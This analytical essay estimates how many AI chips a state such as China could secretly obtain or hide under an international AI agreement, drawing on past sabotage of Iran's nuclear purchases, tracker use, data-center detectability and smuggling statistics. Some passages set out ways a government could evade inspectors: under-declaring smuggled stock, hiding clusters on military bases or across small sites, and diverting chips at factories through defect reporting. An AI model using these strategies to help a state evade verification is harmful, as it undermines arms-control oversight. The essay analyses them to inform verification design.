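The United States and Israel have reportedly tampered with Iran's secret purchases for decades, much as the CIA did with Soviet ones.

The best-known example concerns vacuum pumps. Centrifuges spin in a vacuum, and losing it can destroy hundreds of them. In *Operation Sabotage*, the journalist Eli Lake reports that David Albright told him two American nuclear laboratories had modified pumps bound for Iran and Libya, either to bug them or to make them fail, and that a senior intelligence official confirmed this. A German magazine counted only seven pumps that had ended up in the two countries, including one that reached Iran's Natanz enrichment plant through a trading company in Dubai. Some reports say the Tinners delivered the pumps, but the Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, says it does not know whether they were involved.

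Court documents describe a later operation in more detail. From 2008 to 2012, an Iranian businessman tried to buy strong aluminum tubing from a company in Illinois. American agents let the shipment proceed but replaced the tubes with inferior ones that would have torn apart inside a centrifuge, according to Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article. The Iranians noticed before they installed the tubes and complained to a business associate, who was an undercover agent.

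In January 2025, Iran's vice president Mohammad Javad Zarif acknowledged that Israel had hidden explosives in a centrifuge platform that Iran had bought. He said that sanctions had forced Iran to buy through several dealers instead of directly from factories, and that infiltrating one dealer was enough (ABC News, *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*). Checking the dealers' loyalty might not have helped. In an earlier case, an Iranian official said that the contractor who sold Iran sabotaged pumps had not known about the tampering (Gulf News, *Iran claims sabotage attempt at nuke plant*).

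It is hard to say how much all this slowed Iran down. Production of enriched uranium at Natanz fell from 90 to 70 kilograms a month in late 2008, and at one point fewer than 4,000 of about 8,500 installed centrifuges were running. Sabotage, poor design and inexperience were all possible causes, and Lake quotes an analyst who thought the last two could explain the problems. Production later rose to about 120 kilograms a month, partly because Iran installed more machines.

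However, even the suspicion of sabotage hurts a buyer. A senior American official told Lake that sabotage forced the Iranians to make machine parts themselves. When Iran complained publicly in September 2014 by exhibiting allegedly sabotaged equipment, it gave outsiders new insight into what it had been buying and how, according to King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014).

### Trackers in AI servers

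American authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might go to China. Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (August 2025) cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the supply chain who were aware of it. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The authorities use trackers only in selected shipments under investigation, and Reuters could not determine how often.

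Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly check diverted servers for them, and a court filing quotes a message telling a defendant to look carefully. Missing a tracker is mostly an inconvenience for a reseller whom American police cannot arrest, but it could be a disaster for a covert program because the tracker might reveal the location of the data center.

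There is no public evidence that anyone has altered AI chips to sabotage their buyer, but Chinese officials worry about related risks. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its chips might contain "backdoors" for remote access or control. Nvidia strongly denied that they did.

Checking for alterations takes time and people. If two technicians needed one day to examine and test each server, 12,500 servers would keep 50 people busy for two years, and all 50 would learn about the program. The one-day figure is a guess, and a search for changes inside the chips would take far longer. Checking a sample would be faster but much less reassuring. If one server in 1,000 contained a hidden device, a random check of 100 servers would find nothing about 90 percent of the time.

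A covert AI program could not easily respond as Iran did by making the parts itself, since a shortage of good domestic chips would be its main reason to smuggle. It could use fewer foreign chips, or delay the project while it tested them. An altered chip might also produce occasional errors instead of failing outright, so engineers who saw a training run go wrong would have to decide whether the cause was sabotage or an ordinary bug.

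### How large a hidden data center could be

Once a government has working chips, it needs somewhere to run them. Large clusters are hard to disguise because they use so much electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how well outsiders could find clusters of various sizes.

| Size of cluster | Power | Typical cooling equipment | If nobody tries to hide it |
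|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign outside |

The estimate for 10,000 H100e relies mainly on cooling. A cluster of that size fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment normally found at much larger ones. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers next to a small building therefore stands out in satellite images. The electric utility can also see a steady load of 10 MW, although factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can look similar in its records.

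If a state actively hides the site, however, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They also looked for an upper limit in production figures. Of 20.2 million AI chips made worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unexplained after more research. That is ten times as many as the covert program in these examples would need, so the production figures do little to rule out such a program.

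The 10 MW threshold is based on limited evidence from a single program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below, but the sample included only four of these smaller sites, and the largest used 3.2 MW. The test therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

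Finding a data center in a country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. According to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that its search of news reports, permits and satellite images will miss some obscure data centers, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. At 1 kW per chip, 100 MW would run 100,000 H100s. Epoch was describing American facilities whose owners mostly had no need to deceive anyone.

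The number of H100e that a site below 10 MW can hold also rises every year, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity.

A government could spread its chips over many small sites instead of building one large one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips work together on one large model. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. But every additional site needs buildings, power and staff, and the exposure formula applies to sites as well as deals. If each of 20 sites had a 3 percent chance of discovery per year, the chance that all of them would stay hidden for three years would be only 16 percent. A single site with all 100,000 chips would be riskier only if its own chance of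 discovery exceeded about 46 percent a year.

### Military sites, a controlled press and punishment

These estimates may understate what a powerful state can hide. It can put a cluster on a military base, where large buildings and heavy power use are normal. It can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and order utilities to keep their records secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists countermeasures to each way of detecting a country's secret AI development from outside, including underground sites, data centers inside power plants, and smaller organizations with fewer potential whistleblowers. A government can also keep reports out of its newspapers and imprison people who talk. All three of Grimes's scandals happened in a country where whistleblowers could go to the press, so even the lower leak rate might be too high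 for China.

China has some experience keeping large technical projects secret. It kept its EUV lithography prototype out of the news for most of a year, even though thousands of engineers worked on the project. But people who knew about it eventually spoke to Reuters despite the danger, and foreign intelligence services may have known earlier.

Iran had guarded military sites, a controlled press and the death penalty. In 2008 it hanged Ali Ashtari, an electronics dealer who had confessed to planting Israeli viruses and tracking devices in equipment for senior officers. Foreign intelligence services still kept recruiting Iranians. Hvylya's *CIA defectors enable Stuxnet, the Iran deal and the 2025 air strikes*, which summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*, describes an Iranian scientist with access to Natanz whom the CIA persuaded to return to Iran as a spy. Gary Samore, a former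 American official who worked on the 2015 nuclear deal, recalled that negotiators were confident the deal covered all of Iran's enrichment because the CIA understood the program so well.

Iran may be an unusually easy target, and no such account would include a secret that a government had kept. China's size and stronger security services would probably help it protect a data center at home, but they would help less with the purchase, which depends on sales staff, brokers and shipping agents in other countries. Those people can talk to foreign investigators without Beijing's permission, and some would face prison if they refused.

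## Whether the commercial record is a lower or an upper bound

The number of chips that private traders have smuggled would be a lower bound on what a state could secretly obtain if a state could always do at least as well as the traders. It would be an upper bound if the traders had already bought nearly everything that anyone could smuggle. Both ideas sound plausible, but they can both be true only if a state would get exactly as many chips as the traders did.

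### The argument for a lower bound

The argument has three premises:

1. Private traders moved at least N chips into China in a year.
2. A government can do whatever its traders can do.
3. The conditions under which the traders worked still hold.

If all three are true, the government could secretly obtain at least N chips a year.

N has to be a number that the traders almost certainly reached. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100e, is too high because the true figure is as likely to be below it as above it. The bottom of the 90 percent interval, 189,000 H100e, is safer. But guilty pleas support only about 31,000 H100e across all years, so even the safer number depends on allegations and modeling.

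It is less clear that a government can do whatever its traders can do, because many sellers shared the trade and none moved all N chips alone. A government could probably match the quantity by sending ordinary companies to Shenzhen to buy from all of them without revealing its role. But investigators would learn about some of these chips because the sellers were careless. If investigators eventually learn about 25 percent of smuggled chips, a program that bought 100,000 chips across the whole market would own about 25,000 that investigators know were smuggled to China. Today that would matter little, because investigators would not know who had them. Under an agreement, however, inspectors could ask the Chinese government to show them those chips.

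The licensing rule of November 2026 has already changed conditions for the traders by narrowing the route through Malaysia and Singapore. An agreement would change them far more, because governments that relied on a count of AI chips for their security would have good reason to pay for many more export control officers than the United States employed in 2024.

They could also pay informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards for whistleblowers, asylum for their families, and sting operations against chip owners willing to sell to a covert program. The model for the rewards is an American program for financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a similar program paid 10 percent of the value of a 1,000-chip deal, the informant would get about $3 million,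 much more than many of the warehouse workers and shipping agents in such a deal would earn by keeping quiet.

An agreement would also leave a state buyer fewer commercial buyers to hide among. Chinese companies buy smuggled chips today because they can use them openly at home. If every large data center had to account for its chips, most of these companies would stop buying, and many dealers would go out of business. The government would face less competition for the remaining supply, but investigators who uncovered a large shipment would have fewer innocent explanations for it.

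### The argument for an upper bound

This argument also has three premises:

1. Demand in China was strong enough to draw out nearly all the chips that smugglers could supply.
2. A government has to use the same channels as private buyers.
3. It also has to keep its purchases secret, which makes some of those channels too risky.

If all three are true, the government could obtain at most as many chips as the traders did.

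Prices are the best evidence about whether supply had run out. When supply runs out, buyers bid against each other and the price climbs. In the two earlier deals with known markups, buyers paid 28 and 106 percent above the manufacturer's price, which is modest if sellers could barely find the goods. Epoch's median estimates also imply that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, which would be surprising if smugglers had already been at their limit in 2024.

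In late 2026, dealers in Shenzhen were asking more than five times the factory price for B300 servers, and some said they had none left. Demand may have nearly exhausted the supply, at least for the newest chips. A record of 2026 might therefore be nearer to an upper bound than the record through 2025, but nobody has published an estimate of how many chips smugglers moved in 2026.

The Soviet Union and Iraq bought many of their bulk goods through private middlemen, which partly supports the idea that a government has to use the same channels as everyone else. But a state can open channels that no trader could afford, such as a secretly owned cloud company backed by government credit. It could also try to copy how Huawei obtained dies from TSMC, a channel that smuggling estimates do not cover.

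The premise about secrecy is the strongest of the three. In the earlier example with a 1 percent risk per deal, a cautious government could make only about a seventh as many deals as a trader who accepted even odds of getting caught. That reduction would outweigh a fourfold increase in supply from higher prices.

The commercial record therefore can't be treated in general as either a lower or an upper bound on state procurement. A state has advantages that could let it obtain more chips than the traders, but its need for secrecy could also keep it below their volume. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how damaging exposure would be, and for China that would change as soon as it signed an agreement.

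### Stockpiling before an agreement

Before an agreement, China's government has little to lose if someone discovers smuggled chips on its territory. It could stockpile chips over several years at ordinary prices, while commercial buyers attracted most of the attention.

The state could also let companies do all the buying and later requisition the chips from them. The requisition would involve no foreign seller, customs post or new payment abroad. The lower-bound argument is therefore strongest before an agreement, when the state can in principle take whatever its traders have brought in.

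The next step would be to hide those chips from inspectors, which uncertainty about past smuggling would make easier. If 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips were in the country when an agreement began, the government could declare only 290,000, the bottom of Epoch's interval for smuggling through 2025. Inspectors who had only public estimates could not show that the declaration was false, and the government would keep 370,000 H100e undeclared. If smugglers had moved 1.6 million, the top of the interval, it would keep about 1.3 million undeclared.

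Inspectors could narrow the range with manufacturers' records. When a chip has been diverted, Nvidia or a distributor has a record of selling it to a customer who no longer has it. Inspectors could add up the missing chips worldwide, much as Koopmanschap and Barten did when they estimated that about a million would remain unexplained. But a sales record does not show where a missing chip went. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch had not traced to a particular company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to owners elsewhere, including many small companies with no reason to conceal their chips.

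Losing chips would hurt Chinese companies, which might limit how many the government took from them. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 percent. The government could reduce the harm by taking older chips only after companies had replaced them, but those chips would provide less computing power per kilowatt.

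The engineers who had installed and run the servers would remember them. If an agreement allowed inspectors to interview staff, any of those engineers could tell them that a few hundred servers had been removed. A requisition therefore removes the risk of a leak abroad but increases the risk of one at home. A government could reduce that risk by requisitioning the chips years before negotiations began and giving an ordinary reason, such as a national computing center, but it would need to know by then that it wanted to cheat.

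### What the proposals for agreements assume

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the strictest designs. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100e equals two ordinary servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

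The limit fits the training ban, though it looks extremely low. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum 8-bit speed would need about two years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, while 1,000 would need less than two weeks.

Scher and colleagues do not trust declarations, because each side would assume that the other was hiding chips. They want intelligence agencies and police to search for existing chips using supply records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They argue that these chips would matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. They consider it unlikely that large secret state-run AI facilities exist today but think governments might build some as they realize how much AI matters. They see covert state-backed projects and countries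 that refuse to join as the two main threats to the agreement, and say it is hard to predict how well verification would stop either.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on larger programs, which use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centers follow the rules and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large collection of scattered chips. A sensible cheater would exploit the weakest part of the system, so excellent monitoring at declared sites would achieve little if smuggled chips could remain undeclared.

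Much of the equipment for this monitoring does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers solve several difficult problems, cheaters could get around both the security features in chips and the monitoring devices attached to them. Whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence could start sooner, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. An agreement signed in the next few years would probably rely heavily on these methods, and a government with strong control over its citizens could weaken all three.

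The most optimistic figure comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centers that both can inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario. Large data centers are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the other chips.

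For China today, 98.5 percent would be very hard to achieve. If 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips are a third of China's computing power, the total is about 2 million, and 1.5 percent of that is 30,000. Even if inspectors found every chip that China had bought lawfully or made itself, they would still have to find more than 95 percent of the smuggled ones, for which customer records lead to the wrong customer. The estimate may be more realistic for the scenario's late-2020s setting, when both countries would have far more chips and old smuggled ones would be a smaller share, although 1.5 percent of a larger total would also be more chips.

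In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure: about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centers that countries could declare. This does not mean that anyone has a list of them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch had publicly identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, though it had searched only for the largest sites and had no power to demand answers.

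Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on monitoring known data centers. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading. Koopmanschap and Barten are still fairly confident that an agreement could control new chips, because so few factories make them. If inspectors followed every chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That conclusion covers technical feasibility and leaves out the legal, commercial and political obstacles to controlling chips, which made the smuggling of 2024 and 2025 so easy.

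### When 100,000 hidden chips would matter

Scher and colleagues count hidden chips in absolute terms because their agreement would halt declared AI development, so even a slow secret program could get ahead. In Plan A, the declared projects continue under joint supervision, and a secret program would have to keep up with them. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a program with smuggled chips could not keep up. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage.

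An online discussion of the scenario considered a more drastic alternative, dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. A member of the AI Futures Project said that 100,000 hidden GPUs would not bring much advantage under Plan A but might in a world that had stopped making chips. Over ten years, the hidden program might learn to get 10 to 100 times as much out of the same hardware. A critic replied that espionage would have a more than 70 percent chance of exposing such a program, and that it would shrink without replacement GPUs, which probably wear out after about five years of use. These estimates were informal, and nobody has tested them.

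Better algorithms would also make a fixed number of hidden chips more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 H100e could do after two years what would take 90,000 today. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, but research is even harder to monitor. Scher cites a study which found that developers had used less than 8 H100e to work out about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret program would still need a large cluster to find out which ideas work at scale.

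### China, smaller states and states that make chips

China's smuggling record is hard to apply to other countries. The trade grew because China has a large AI industry that could use the chips, and dozens of dealers who competed to supply it. A heavily sanctioned country such as Iran could buy from the same dealers, but it would have to pay their prices and then get the chips across another border. Such a country could almost certainly obtain far fewer than 480,000 H100e a year, so China's record is an upper bound, though not a very useful one. The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion could not think of anyone besides the United States and China who might attempt a secret program with 100,000 GPUs.

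Some smaller countries can buy American chips lawfully. Before an agreement, such a country could order the chips it wanted and later leave some out of its declaration. The United States could do the same on a much larger scale. Neither would need to smuggle anything, so smuggling volumes don't show how much they could hide. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and visits.

A state that makes its own chips can also take them from the production line. Measured by the rated speed of the chips, Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A chip sent directly from a Chinese factory to a secret site in China crosses no border and needs no foreign seller.

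The estimates that Tang and Tran cite imply fewer than 500,000 Chinese chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. If the government secretly diverted 5 percent of them, it would gain at most 25,000 H100e in a year. The Council on Foreign Relations study *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a much higher figure, 2 million Huawei chips for 2026, but calls the assumptions behind it very aggressive. Five percent of that would be 100,000 chips, or about 60,000 H100e if each delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek reportedly found for the Ascend 910C.

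Inspectors at the factory might miss a diversion of this size, because chipmaking always produces some defective parts. If 75 percent of processors survive assembly and the factory reports 70 percent, it can divert one working processor in 15 without recording it. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the rejected parts as well as the finished ones. Only three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include inspections of chip factories, though six include some way of tracking production.

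The table sets out how China's smuggling record relates to what each kind of state could secretly obtain.

| State | Chips hidden before an agreement | Chips bought after it begins |
|---|---|---|
| China | Roughly a lower bound, because the state can requisition smuggled chips | Neither bound, and probably too high |
| Sanctioned state without an AI industry | Upper bound, probably far too high | Upper bound, even further from the truth |
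| State that can import chips lawfully | No clear relation | No clear relation |

China's own production would come on top of the figures in the first row.

### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation can show how much the answers for China differ and why. It multiplies Epoch's median estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100e, by three assumed factors that nobody has measured.

- **Usable share.** Some of the trade may be too public for a secret program. The low value is 18 percent, the share of chips that Epoch's median assumption places outside the dealer network. The high value is 100 percent.
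- **Price effect.** Higher prices may have no effect on supply, or they may quadruple it. A fourfold increase would follow if the price doubled and the supply elasticity were 2.
- **Supply left open by an agreement.** The calculation assumes that tracking and inspections would block 95 percent of the supply and leave 5 percent.

| Usable share | Price effect | H100e per year under 2025 conditions | H100e per year under an agreement |
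|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | None | 86,000 | 4,300 |
| 18% | Fourfold | 346,000 | 17,000 |
| 100% | None | 480,000 | 24,000 |
| 100% | Fourfold | 1.9 million | 96,000 |

Under 2025 conditions, the results range from about a fifth of the commercial volume to four times that volume. With the assumed agreement, the highest of the four results is a fifth of the commercial volume.

The top figure of 1.9 million H100e is hard to believe. At the 2025 mix of models, it would be about 1.1 million chips in one year, more than 5 percent of all the AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Epoch thinks smuggling is unlikely to reach the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to get much closer to the largest American cloud companies. Prices in late 2026 also give reason to doubt the fourfold effect, since they rose by more than that and some dealers still ran out of servers.

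The 18 percent figure is only a stand-in for discreet supply. It is the share for companies that arrange their own imports, and Epoch's interval for it runs from 4 to 43 percent. That range alone would move the lowest result under 2025 conditions from 86,000 H100e to anywhere between 19,000 and 206,000. A government might be unable to use those companies' methods, or it might copy them and expand their use well beyond 18 percent.

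The next table compares how much each input can change the result.

| Input | Range | Largest value divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Supply left open | 5% (agreement) to 100% (no agreement) | 20 |
| Smuggling in 2025 | 189,000 to 1.29 million H100e (Epoch's 90 percent interval) | 6.8 |
| Usable share | 18% to 100% | 5.6 |
| Price effect | None to fourfold | 4 |

The effect of an agreement matters most, because it can change the answer about three times as much as all the uncertainty about how many chips smugglers moved in 2025. So although better research on past smuggling would help inspectors estimate the hidden stock at the start of an agreement, it would help them much less to predict purchases afterwards.

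The 5 percent assumption also has the least evidence behind it. If an agreement left only 1 percent of the supply open, the lowest and highest results would be about 900 and 19,000 H100e. If it left 20 percent open, they would be 17,000 and 384,000.

We can check whether 5 percent is reasonable by considering where smugglers could still get chips if inspectors tracked every new one. They might steal some in transit, buy old ones in countries outside the agreement, or bribe someone to report working chips as broken. If 5 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips failed each year, owners would retire about a million annually. Smugglers who obtained working chips equal to 1 percent of that number would have about 10,000. At the 2025 mix of models, these would supply about 17,000 H100e, well within the range in the table. The failure rate and the 1 percent are guesses too, but the example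 suggests that inspectors would have to watch chips being destroyed as carefully as they watched new ones arrive.

Whether such quantities would be dangerous depends on the agreement's limits. The strict limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations per training run. At half of maximum 8-bit speed, 4,300 H100e (the lowest estimate) would reach 10^24 operations in less than three days but would need more than seven years to reach 10^27. At the same speed, 96,000 H100e (the highest estimate) could do so in about four months.

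A government with 96,000 H100e would also have to house them. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. At the 2025 mix of models, 96,000 H100e would be about 56,000 chips, enough for 11 such clusters. The lowest estimate, about 2,500 chips, would fit in one.

These figures cover a single year, but a program could keep buying. If every chip lasted five years, the program's stock would level off at five times its annual purchases, between about 22,000 and 480,000 H100e in the four cases. The government that hid 370,000 H100e when it signed would start with a larger stock than this in every case except the highest. But its stock would shrink as chips wore out, and it would then have to start buying under the conditions the agreement had created.
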